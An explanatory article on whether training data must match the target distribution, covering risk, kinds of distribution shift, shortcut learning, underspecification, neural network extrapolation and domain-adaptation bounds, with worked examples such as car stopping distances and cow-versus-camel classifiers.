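# Whether training data must match the target distribution, and whether first-principles reasoning can replace it

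## What does it mean for training data to match the target?

Machine learning builds predictors from examples instead of written rules. A developer collects cases with known answers, such as emails that people have sorted into spam and not spam, and an algorithm adjusts a predictor until its answers match most of the known ones. The developer then applies the predictor to new cases whose answers aren't known. Its accuracy on them depends heavily on how closely they resemble the original examples. A spam filter built from one office's mail may do badly on another's, and a system that reads X-rays well at one hospital may do worse at another with a different scanner.

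Physics and engineering offer another way to make predictions. An engineer can calculate the load at which a new bridge will fail before anyone has built one like it. There are therefore two questions: how far a learned predictor can go beyond its training data, and whether a sufficiently capable reasoner, human or machine, could work from general laws and background knowledge instead. Both require a precise account of what it means for data to match the cases of interest, which statistics provides.

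### Examples, loss and risk

An example is a pair made up of an input x, such as the text of an email, and the right answer y, such as spam or not spam, also called a label. A predictor f is any rule that turns inputs into answers, and a loss function assigns a number to each mistake. For yes-or-no questions, the usual loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, *Statistical Learning Theory*, 2008). For numerical answers, it is often the square of the error.

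A distribution describes how often each pair of input and answer occurs. It includes the answers because the input seldom determines the answer completely. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf use the example of guessing a person's sex from height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 m tall are men, the best possible guess at that height is still wrong 40% of the time, and more data will not lower that error rate.

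The risk of a predictor is its expected loss under a stated distribution, so one predictor has as many risks as there are distributions to try it on. Write P for the training distribution, from which the training examples come, and Q for the target distribution, the distribution of the cases on which people will use the predictor. The corresponding risks are R_P(f) and R_Q(f), and any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes

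R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f),

where Δ is the price of changing distributions. The equation is true by definition and guarantees nothing by itself. Δ may be zero or enormous, or even negative if the target cases happen to be easier.

A developer can't compute either risk directly, because P and Q are unknown. The developer has only a finite list of examples from P, and the average loss over that list, the training error, usually makes a predictor look better than it is. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares choosing a predictor to choosing an archer for a competition based on one trial shot each. If there are enough bad archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf make a related point with a physical experiment, in which x is the weight of an object and y is the force needed to pull it over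 a rough surface. A wiggly curve can pass through every measured point, while a straight line misses some of them slightly. The curve then has zero training error, but it has a high risk if the straight line is the true relation, just as the line has a high risk if the curve is. The developer can't tell from the training error which relation is true.

### Independent draws, and what a held-out test estimates

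Connecting a list of examples to a risk requires an assumption about where the examples came from. The standard theory assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution P, and that the cases the predictor is later used on are further draws from P. Textbooks shorten this to "i.i.d.", for "independent and identically distributed". P can be any distribution.

That is still a strong assumption. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf think the independence part is safe for handwritten digits collected from many different people, but badly wrong for drug discovery. Testing whether a chemical compound is useful takes expensive laboratory work, so chemists have labels for relatively few compounds. They chose those few carefully, so the labelled compounds are not a random sample.

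Where the assumption does hold, there is a simple way to estimate risk. The developer sets some examples aside at random, keeps them out of training, and counts the mistakes on them afterwards. If there are m held-out examples and the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard result about averages of independent quantities) gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|held-out error − R(f)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2m ).

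With 10,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a paper on the limits of passive data collection, stresses that the result holds for any predictor, learning algorithm and training set.

But the R in that inequality is the risk under whichever distribution supplied the held-out examples. That is usually P, because the developer has split one dataset in two, so held-out accuracy estimates only the risk under P. Ten million more emails from the same office would shrink the margin almost to zero but leave the filter's risk on another office's mail as uncertain as before. Estimating R_Q requires test cases drawn from Q. Applying the inequality to R_Q assumes the test cases meet this requirement, which depends on how the developer collected the data.

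Even the estimate of R_P is reliable only while the test set stays fresh. Hardt and Recht's textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), warns that a developer who tries many models on one test set and keeps the best will underestimate its error, sometimes substantially. This is the archery problem again, now with the test set instead of the training set. With language models, public test questions can also end up in the training text. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes a check in which researchers write new questions and test statistically whether they could have come from the same distribution as the public set. If they could have, the researchers attribute a large enough drop in accuracy on the new questions to the model's exposure to the public ones. Fixing these problems improves the estimate of R_P but does not change Δ. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine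 Learning Benchmarks*, lists poor transfer from benchmarks to the real world as a separate complaint from overfitting to the test.

### Four kinds of shift

A distribution over inputs and answers factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y),

where P(y | x) is the probability of the answer y given the input x. The standard names for shifts mostly record which of these factors stays put. The table follows the classifications in Zhao and in Michel's thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021).

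| Shift | What stays the same | What changes | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The answer that goes with a given input | How often each input occurs | A digit reader built from adults' handwriting meets children's handwriting |
| Label shift | What the inputs look like for a given answer | How often each answer occurs | A program that tells flu from colds goes from September into January |
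| Concept shift | Nothing in particular | The answer that goes with a given input | A term of abuse becomes slang for approval |
| Subpopulation shift | The task within each group | The proportions of the groups | A speech recogniser moves to a city with a different mix of accents |

Under covariate shift the old rule remains correct, but a predictor can still fail if it learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the target cases. Under label shift, the best prediction for the same input can change. Suppose 80% of flu patients and 10% of patients with a cold have a fever. If flu makes up a tenth of the cases, a feverish patient has flu with probability 0.47; if it makes up half, the probability is 0.89. The best guess for a patient with a fever changes from cold to flu, even though neither illness has changed. As a rough guide, *Learning Neural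 Models for Natural Language Processing* suggests assuming covariate shift where the input causes the answer, and label shift where the answer causes the input, as an illness causes its symptoms.

Subpopulation shift changes a predictor's overall risk by changing how much each group counts in the average. If group k makes up a share β_k of the target cases and the predictor's risk on that group is R_k, the overall risk is the sum of β_k R_k over all groups. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for speakers with a common accent and 30% wrong for speakers with a rare one. Its overall error rate is 7.5% when one speaker in ten has the rare accent, and 27.5% when nine in ten do.

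Concept shift is the worst of the four. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), an experimental study of methods that estimate how common each class is, ranks it as the hardest kind for any method that learns from examples, because none can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers. In the slang case, which comes from the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), no amount of old text would have prepared a predictor for the change. Michel's definition of concept shift keeps the distribution of inputs fixed while the rule changes, but Zhao's does not require anything to stay fixed.

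Michel also cites Widmer and Kubat's suggestion that concept shift comes from some "unknown context". For example, two translators may render the same sentence differently because they had different educations. If the dataset recorded each translator's education, what looked like a change of rule might be a stable rule with one more input. The name of a shift thus depends partly on what the dataset records. It also depends on the assumption that some part of the distribution is stable, and Zhao considers failing to check whether that assumption is believable the most common mistake in this area.

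### Inside and outside the support

The size of the damage often depends more on whether P could have produced the new cases at all. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. If Q only changes the proportions within the support of P, and the right answers stay the same, R_Q is a differently weighted average of the same errors, so it cannot exceed the predictor's error on the worst input in that support. That error may be large, but enough data from P would reveal it.

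There is no such upper limit outside the support, as Zhao shows with a short proof. Let A be a set of inputs that P never produces but Q sometimes does, and suppose there are two worlds where the right answers are opposite on A and the same everywhere else. The training data are the same in both worlds, so a learning algorithm produces the same predictor in both. For every input in A, that predictor is wrong in one of the two worlds.

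Learned predictors sometimes succeed outside the support. The proof implies that when they do, their success comes from something besides the training data, such as a correct assumption that similar inputs have similar answers. The line between inside and outside the support is also blurry in practice, because an input can lie inside the support and still be so rare that the training sample contains no example of it.

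We can say roughly where the training distribution ends for handwritten digits or the speeds of cars, but this is much harder for language models. Out-of-distribution tests traditionally left out a category, for example by training a model on cats and dogs and testing it on horses. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images and text together, rejects this method for models trained on open-world data, since nobody can list the categories that such data contain. Checking whether an input has occurred before doesn't help either, because almost any long question is a new string of words, and most such questions are ordinary. Zhao adds that the training mixture is usually opaque, so a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles something in that mixture. The target also includes more than topics, such as the style of the prompts, the tools a model has to use, and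 how its answers are scored.

True out-of-distribution datasets are hard to define for models with massive training sets, so researchers who need a clean boundary have to build one. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this in what its researchers call a toy setup, using TinyStories, a collection of GPT-4-generated stories that they expected to be free of typos. A model trained from scratch on that collection, one character at a time, would have essentially no exposure to misspelling. The researchers then put a single typo into each of a chosen percentage of the words, which let them set the size of the shift.

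### Prediction from first principles

A first-principles prediction is calculated from general laws and measured quantities, without examples of the predicted outcome. A car's stopping distance is a convenient case because a learned rule and a calculation can both get it wrong, for different reasons.

A driver who sees an obstacle travels on at speed v for a reaction time t, which takes up a distance vt. The brakes must then remove the car's kinetic energy, ½mv², where m is its mass. On a level road, friction between tyres and surface can supply a force of at most μmg. Here μ is the coefficient of friction, the ratio of the friction force to the weight, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Force times braking distance equals the energy, the mass cancels, and the whole stopping distance is

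d = vt + v² / (2μg).

Suppose the reaction time is 1 second and the coefficient of friction μ is 0.7, a plausible value for a dry road. A learner that uses no physics gets three recorded stopping distances, at 20, 40 and 60 km/h, and fits a straight line to them by least squares.

| Speed | Formula, dry road (μ = 0.7) | Straight line from the three dry stops | Formula, wet road (μ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
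| 20 km/h | 7.8 m | 7.1 m | 9.5 m |
| 40 km/h | 20.1 m | 21.6 m | 26.8 m |
| 60 km/h | 36.9 m | 36.1 m | 52.1 m |
| 120 km/h | 114 m | 80 m | 175 m |

The line errs by at most 1.5 m at the three training speeds, so its average error cannot exceed 1.5 m however those speeds are mixed, and a held-out test at the same speeds would reveal no problem. At 120 km/h, the line underestimates the distance by 34 m. The law relating speed to distance has not changed, but 120 km/h is outside the range of the data, and the braking term, which grows with the square of the speed, dominates there.

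A different learner could have done better by fitting a parabola to the same three stops. That parabola matches the formula and gives 114 m at 120 km/h. But infinitely many other curves also pass through those three points, and the points alone give no reason to prefer the parabola.

The formula needs no recorded stops, so no speed can fall outside its training range. It does need t and μ, which are parameters, meaning quantities that the laws don't determine and that must be measured. On a wet road with μ = 0.4, the car needs about 175 m to stop from 120 km/h, but a person who still uses μ = 0.7 gets 114 m. That 61 m error is well above the straight line's error on the dry road, even though the person's physics is correct. For a learner that records only speed, rain is a concept shift, because the stopping distance at 60 km/h rises from 37 m to 52 m. If the records had included friction,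 the same rule would hold in all weather, and the wet road would be an input outside the support.

To a first approximation, one can repair the formula without braking from 120 km/h in the rain, by dragging a block of tyre rubber over the wet surface and dividing the pull by the block's weight. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf use this experiment to illustrate curve fitting. A pull of 40 newtons on a block that weighs 100 newtons gives μ = 0.4, and the formula then gives 175 m. But the measurement may not match the driver's conditions either, because it comes from one surface, one kind of rubber, one depth of water and one sliding speed. A driver who relies on it assumes that the road ahead is like the patch where somebody pulled the block.

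## Why do accurate predictors fail on different data?

Many curves pass through the three stops in the braking example, but they give different predictions for 120 km/h. Any finite set of examples excludes many rules, but the rules that remain can give different answers for inputs nobody has recorded. Philosophers call this underdetermination. A learning algorithm must return one of the remaining rules, so something besides the data has to determine which one.

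*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose somebody has tried six kinds and found none tasty, and the two untried kinds differ only in smell. Four rules fit this experience perfectly. The last column of the table shows how many mistakes an algorithm makes if it predicts "not tasty" for both untried kinds.

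| Possible truth | Untried kind without smell | Untried kind with smell | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not tasty | Not tasty | 0 of 2 |
| 2 | Not tasty | Tasty | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | Tasty | Not tasty | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | Tasty | Tasty | 2 of 2 |

Any other pair of predictions gives the same four numbers in a different order. If the four possible truths are equally likely, every algorithm is wrong half the time on the untried bowls.

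### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem, which dates from the 1990s, generalises the oatmeal table. Suppose there are m possible inputs and two possible answers, with the usual loss of 1 for each mistake. An algorithm A receives a sample S of n examples from a distribution P, with n smaller than m. Let R_{P∖S} be its risk on cases from P that are not in the sample. Now average over all samples, and then over all possible distributions P with equal weight (U stands for this uniform weighting). For every algorithm,

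E_{P∼U, S∼Pⁿ} [ R_{P∖S}(A(S)) ] = 1/2.

On average over all possible problems, then, no algorithm beats random guessing on inputs it has not seen. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies this result to methods for choosing between algorithms. Cross-validation, the standard practice, compares several algorithms on held-back examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors, while anti-cross-validation keeps the one with the most. Over all possible problems, the two methods perform equally well on average.

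The result depends on giving every possible labelling of the unseen inputs the same weight, so it doesn't show that the two methods are equally good on real problems. Under that assumption, the labels already seen carry no information about the others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite critics who describe this as a universe in which learning is impossible by definition. Wolpert doesn't claim that the real world is like this, but he argues that knowing real problems are not uniformly distributed isn't enough to justify preferring one algorithm over another. The user also needs some reason to think that the algorithm's biases match the regularities in the world.

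Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this misplaces the burden of proof, since whoever assumes a uniform distribution ought to justify it. They still accept that any algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. This claim is weaker and needs no averaging. They add that many standard methods take a second input, a class of candidate rules that the developer chooses. Theory can then show that a method does about as well as that class allows, but the developer must still judge whether the class suits the problem.

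The theorem also concerns inputs missing from a sample, under a single distribution P. It does not by itself explain why a predictor that does well on held-out cases from P fails on Q. That depends on which predictor real learning algorithms produce when more than one fits the data.

### Inductive bias

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another that fits the training data equally well. Examples include a preference for smooth curves or for short formulas. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) lists four things that shape inductive bias in a neural network: the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation procedure. Developers often choose these for convenience, so they may not know which preferences they have built in.

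Some researchers think that one general bias, towards simplicity, suits nearly all problems of interest. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) argues for this on theoretical grounds, and *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) adds experiments. Goldblum and colleagues measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Almost all data drawn uniformly at random are incompressible, but they could use trained networks to compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried. They also found that the language model GPT-3 assigned higher probability to number sequences generated by short expressions, and that even untrained models with random weights did so.

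Wolpert had already objected that arguments of this kind assume a particular distribution over problems. That seems right, but the compression results at least give an empirical reason for the assumption. These results are less informative about shifted data. If the simplest rule that works on P relies on a feature that changes in Q, a bias towards simplicity makes failure on Q more likely.

*Rethinking GA²Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different bias helps where data are missing. It compared LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees, with a model that adds up smooth curves for single features and pairs of features. Both models were trained on data with connected regions removed, chosen to be hard to predict from the rest, and then tested inside those regions. Accuracy was measured with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always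 guessing the average. The smooth model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets. Averaged over all 22, its R² fell by 0.25 less (bootstrap p = 0.006).

Two datasets account for much of that average, and without them it falls to about 0.10. The researchers also chose the 22 datasets partly by how the two models had performed on them, for example dropping those on which both failed. The experiment therefore supports only the modest claim that smoothness often helps fill gaps in tables of numbers. It does not test predictions beyond the range of the data.

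### Shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects, because it had learned to use location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training set indicated that shape was the intended rule. A convolutional network could not easily have relied on location, because it applies the same filters at every position in an image.

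The same thing happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate to make predictions. They also describe laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

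An example shows why a well-designed learner would rely on a shortcut. Suppose a predictor must tell cows from camels, which are equally common, by the background (grass or sand) and the animal's outline. In training, the background indicates the right animal in 95% of photographs. The outline does so in 85%, because many photographs are blurred. The two features are independent given the animal.

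The weight of each piece of evidence is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. This is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the background and ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for the outline. If the evidence is independent, the best rule adds the log-odds that favour each animal and picks the larger total. When the features disagree, the background's 2.94 exceeds the outline's 1.73, so the best rule always follows the background. But the background might be right in only 10% of the target photographs, perhaps because they come from a country where cows graze on dry ground and camels live on green farms.

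| What the features indicate | Share in training | Share in target | Best training rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80.75% | 8.5% | Right |
| Background right, outline wrong | 14.25% | 1.5% | Right |
| Background wrong, outline right | 4.25% | 76.5% | Wrong |
| Both wrong | 0.75% | 13.5% | Wrong |

The predictor's error rises from 5% in training to 90% in the target. A rule that used only the outline would have an error of 15% in both, but anyone choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would reject it. More training photographs would not help, because they would only make the estimates of 95% and 85% more precise. The predictor's confidence is not a reliable warning either. When the features agree, it calculates a 99% probability of being right. In the target, they agree in 22% of photographs, and the predictor is wrong on 61% of those.

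Real networks may do worse than this ideal rule, which at least uses the outline. Geirhos and colleagues note that the most common loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple feature that works. A network might then ignore the outline, and would have no feature to use in photographs without a background.

### Equal test scores, different rules

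D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied cases where the training data don't favour any particular rule, unlike the cow example, where they favour the wrong one. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that score about equally well on held-out data. If those predictors work differently, which one training returns may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its examples.

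An epidemic is a simple example. In a standard model, each infected person passes on the disease at rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so we can infer only that difference from early case counts. A β of 0.3 per day with D = 10 and a β of 0.7 per day with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early counts equally well. But in the model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 30% for the first pair and under 5% for the second.

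This failure happens even though the equations are correct, since D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the same model they fitted. The forecast depended on the starting value they gave the fitting procedure for D. Correct equations still need parameter values, as the braking formula needs one for friction, so the remedy in practice is outside information, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

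Neural networks that perform almost equally well on a standard test can differ much more on other data. Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed. On the standard ImageNet test set, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones. In another test, 100 language models had very similar accuracy at judging whether sentences mean the same thing, but differed greatly in how strongly they associated occupations with gender.

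All 50 image classifiers lost roughly 50 points or more on pixelated images, while the copies differed from one another by only a few points. Underspecification explains only those differences. The much larger shared loss must come from something the copies have in common, such as their architecture or the absence of pixelated images from the training set.

### Whether larger models escape

Larger models trained on more data do better, but arbitrary differences between copies remain. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the image test on 30 copies of a bigger network that had first trained on 300 million images. Average accuracy on pixelated images was 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for the smaller network, and the copies agreed more closely. But on images with altered contrast, the standard deviation across copies was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the smaller network. Those models date from 2020,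 so the results are only an early indication of how scale affects these differences.

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem persists in today's large models, because many settings of the weights achieve equally low loss but compute their answers in different ways. They are concerned with AI alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what people want. If two models can pass the same tests by different internal methods, the tests don't establish how either will behave in new conditions. The position paper reasons from earlier research and includes no new measurements of large models.

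They also describe a way in which a learner could prefer a simple rule that fits the data slightly worse. In Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible settings of the weights by how well they explain the data, the penalty on a solution after n examples is approximately

n × (average loss) + λ × ln n,

where λ measures the solution's complexity, and the lowest penalty wins. Suppose a simple rule has an average loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, and a λ that is lower by 50. The simple rule wins until n reaches roughly 55,000, because n grows faster than ln n. If the complex rule is the intended one, a learner with fewer examples would settle on the wrong rule even though the data favour the right one. The formula is an approximation for large n, and ordinary training is not Bayesian, so Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer the link to real networks as a hypothesis.

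### Far from the training data

Shortcuts can fail on inputs that look ordinary. The network's architecture influences the prediction much more when an input lies far outside the range of the training data. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative numbers and leave positive numbers unchanged. The graph of a ReLU is therefore two straight lines joined at a bend. The graph of a ReLU network with a single input is a chain of straight segments, and it continues in a straight line after the last bend.

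Xu and colleagues proved a sharper result in 2021, which the slides *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* summarise. Take a two-layer ReLU network f after training by gradient descent, and move away from the origin in a direction v, to the point x = tv. As t grows,

f(x + hv) − f(x) → β_v h,

and the gap closes at a rate of order 1/t. Every further step of length h then changes the prediction by nearly the same amount, whatever the true relation does. The proof assumes an idealised kind of training, the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is so wide that its weights barely move. Under the same assumption, the network does learn a linear target correctly everywhere if the training data cover all directions and there are enough of them.

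Stopping distance is not linear in speed. Suppose a ReLU network matched the dry-road formula exactly up to 60 km/h and then kept the slope it had there. At 120 km/h it would predict 94 m, which is 20 m too short.

Other architectures extrapolate differently. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that networks built from tanh or sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at both ends, approach a constant exponentially fast as their inputs grow. Such a network would eventually predict that driving faster adds nothing to the stopping distance. The survey *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025) describes polynomial networks, which multiply features together and extrapolate as polynomials. They could in principle follow the v² term, but the theorem limits only the polynomial's degree and doesn't guarantee the right coefficients.

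Carrying these results over to other networks by intuition is risky. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a GELU network diverged on both sides in one measurement, even though GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, flattens out on one side and grows on the other.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that as inputs move away from the training distribution, a deep network's predictions often move towards a constant rather than towards extreme values. This constant is close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. The finding is an observed tendency, whereas the ReLU theorem describes the limit along a straight line in an idealised network. The two are compatible if the limiting slope is near zero. Predictions near this constant may be safer than confident extreme ones, but they still ignore the input.

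### When the rule itself changes

In all these cases, a better rule could have worked on both the training and the target data, but under concept shift there may be no such rule. In the braking example, no function of speed alone is right on both dry and wet roads. Likewise, someone who had identified β and D exactly would still forecast the epidemic incorrectly if people began to avoid each other and β fell.

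The cow example shows how hard it can be to tell a shortcut from a changed rule. In training, 77% of photographs with a grass background and a camel's outline show cows, because the outline is less reliable than the background. In the target, only 2% do. The most likely answer has therefore changed for a predictor that receives just these two features. If the predictor receives the whole photograph, the rule is the same in both datasets, provided the picture is clear enough to show which animal it is.

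The fix for the predictor depends on whether the existing inputs determine the answer in both the training data and the target. If they do, a better rule may be enough, and photographs of cows on sand would help the developer find it. If they don't, the developer needs either another measurement, such as the friction of the road, or new labelled examples from the target.

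## What can be guaranteed when the two distributions differ?

A developer who moves a spam filter to a new office usually has labelled examples from the training distribution P and many unlabelled cases (the new office's unsorted mail) from the target distribution Q. Researchers call this problem domain adaptation. Any guarantee has to limit R_Q, the error on target cases, without using target labels. That is possible under some assumptions. The most convenient are covariate shift, where the answer to each input stays the same, and overlap, where P can produce every input that Q can.

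### Reweighting the examples

Under these two assumptions, examples from P are enough to estimate R_Q. Write L(x) for the average loss of a predictor f on input x. Then

R_Q(f) = Σ Q(x) L(x) = Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · L(x).

The last expression is an average over the training distribution, with each example weighted by w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). These ratios are called importance weights, and Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper is the usual reference for training with them.

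The speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for a common accent and 30% for a rare one. Suppose the rare accent makes up 10% of the training examples and 90% of the target. The weights are 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for the common accent and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the rare one. The weighted average error on the training examples is 0.9 × 1/9 × 5% + 0.1 × 9 × 30% = 27.5%, which equals the target error.

The cost is precision. Of 10,000 training examples, only 1,000 have the rare accent, and they receive nine tenths of the total weight. If the losses have the same variance σ² in both groups, the variance of the weighted estimate is

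σ² × (0.9²/1,000 + 0.1²/9,000) ≈ σ²/1,230.

The 10,000 examples are therefore worth about 1,230 examples from the target. This effective sample size is n divided by the mean squared weight, which here is 0.9 × (1/9)² + 0.1 × 9² = 8.11. With 1,230 examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points, instead of 1.4 with 10,000.

The effective sample size shrinks quickly as more features shift. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is true in half of the training cases and 70% of the target cases. The mean squared weight is 1.16, so 10,000 examples are worth about 8,600. But the weights of independent features multiply, so with 20 such features the examples are worth about 510, and with 50 they are worth six. If P never produces an input that Q does produce, the weight Q(x)/P(x) is undefined for that input because P(x) is zero.

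Reweighting can also make a predictor much worse if the right answers have changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with two problems that look identical to the learner. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner can only choose a cut-off, answering "yes" below it and "no" above it. The training inputs are spread evenly, and the right answer is "yes" except between 0.7 and 0.9. The best cut-off for the training data is 0.7, with an error of 10%.

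Now suppose all the target inputs lie above 0.9. A learner that reweights will fit only that range, where the training answers are "yes", and will move its cut-off to 1. This reduces the target error from 100% to zero if the target answers are also "yes", but raises it from zero to 100% if they are "no". The developer has the same labelled training data and unlabelled target data in both cases, and so cannot tell whether to reweight.

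### A bound that does not need overlap

Some guarantees hold even when P and Q have no inputs in common. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, fix a class H of candidate rules for yes-or-no questions, such as all cut-offs on one number. They prove that every rule f in H satisfies

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

R_P(f) is the error that a held-out test estimates. The next term, ½ d(P, Q), uses pairs of rules in H to measure how much the inputs differ between P and Q. It is the largest gap, over all such pairs, between how often the two rules disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. The term λ is R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*), where h* is the rule in H with the lowest total error on the two distributions.

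The proof takes three steps. If f is wrong about a target case, either h* is wrong about it too or the two rules disagree, so R_Q(f) is at most R_Q(h*) plus the rate at which f and h* disagree under Q. Their disagreement rate is at most ½ d(P, Q) higher under Q than under P. Under P, the two rules can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most R_P(f) + R_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

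Estimating the divergence term requires no labels. A developer can train a classifier to tell training inputs from target inputs and measure its error rate e, averaged over the two groups. The estimate of ½ d(P, Q) is 1 − 2e, which ranges from 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing to 1 when it makes no errors. At 1, the bound is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 1.

In practice the estimate is less reliable than it looks. It requires the best classifier from a class built out of pairs of rules in H, and finding that classifier is computationally intractable even for linear rules. Developers therefore use an ordinary classifier, which can miss differences and so underestimate the divergence, but the guarantee needs an upper limit on it. The estimate also depends on H. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two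 intermingled datasets that a linear classifier can't separate but a nonlinear one separates fairly well.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, using linear classifiers to predict whether a review of clothing was positive. When they trained on book or DVD reviews as well as clothing reviews, the divergence alone was well above ½, so the bound allowed error rates worse than a coin toss. The bound still indicated relative difficulty, since more distant kinds of product led to higher test errors.

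Nobody can estimate λ without target labels. The researchers assumed that it was negligible for the reviews, because a rule that counts words of praise and complaint should work for any product. This assumption is plausible, but it is a judgement about language and does not follow from the data. Most of the bounds in Redko and colleagues' survey also contain a term that cannot be estimated.

### Making the inputs look alike

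The bound suggests transforming the inputs until the two distributions look the same. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. Its images differ from those of other scanners, and a system that found the correspondences between them would save experts from annotating new images. Many methods train a neural network to find features that have the same distribution in both datasets and predict the training labels well. But *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which both conditions hold and the target error is still high.

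For example, suppose hospital A records the brightness of a spot on an X-ray as a number between 0 and 1, and values above 0.5 mean disease. Hospital B stores its images as negatives, on a scale from 2 to 3, so values below 2.5 mean disease. The rule "disease between 0.5 and 2.5" is right at both hospitals. If H contains all such intervals, λ is zero, while ½ d(P, Q) is 1 because the two sets of inputs don't overlap.

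To make the inputs match, a developer might subtract 2 from hospital B's values. If brightness is spread evenly at both hospitals, the two distributions are now identical and the divergence is zero. But a brightness of 0.7 now means disease at A and health at B. Any rule that is right at one hospital is wrong at the other, so λ has risen from 0 to 1. Subtracting B's values from 3 would have matched the inputs just as well and kept the answers consistent. Only labels from hospital B could show which transformation was correct.

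### When no algorithm can succeed

All these guarantees depend on assumptions that the developer cannot fully check, and no algorithm can do without them. This follows from the two-worlds argument about inputs outside the support, which also gives a minimum error. Let A be a set of inputs that P never produces, and let Q(A) be the share of target cases that fall in A. Unlabelled target cases don't help the learner, because they are the same in both worlds. Its predictor is wrong about each case in A in at least one world, so the two target risks add up to at least Q(A), and at least one of them is Q(A)/2 or more. If 40% of target cases lie outside the support of P, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 20%.

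One could add assumptions to exclude such pairs of worlds, and three common candidates are covariate shift, a small divergence and a small λ. By the bound, a small divergence and a small λ are enough together. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either of them. With covariate shift and only one of the other two, for every learner and any sample sizes, there is a set of right answers for which the target error is at least ½ with probability at least ½.

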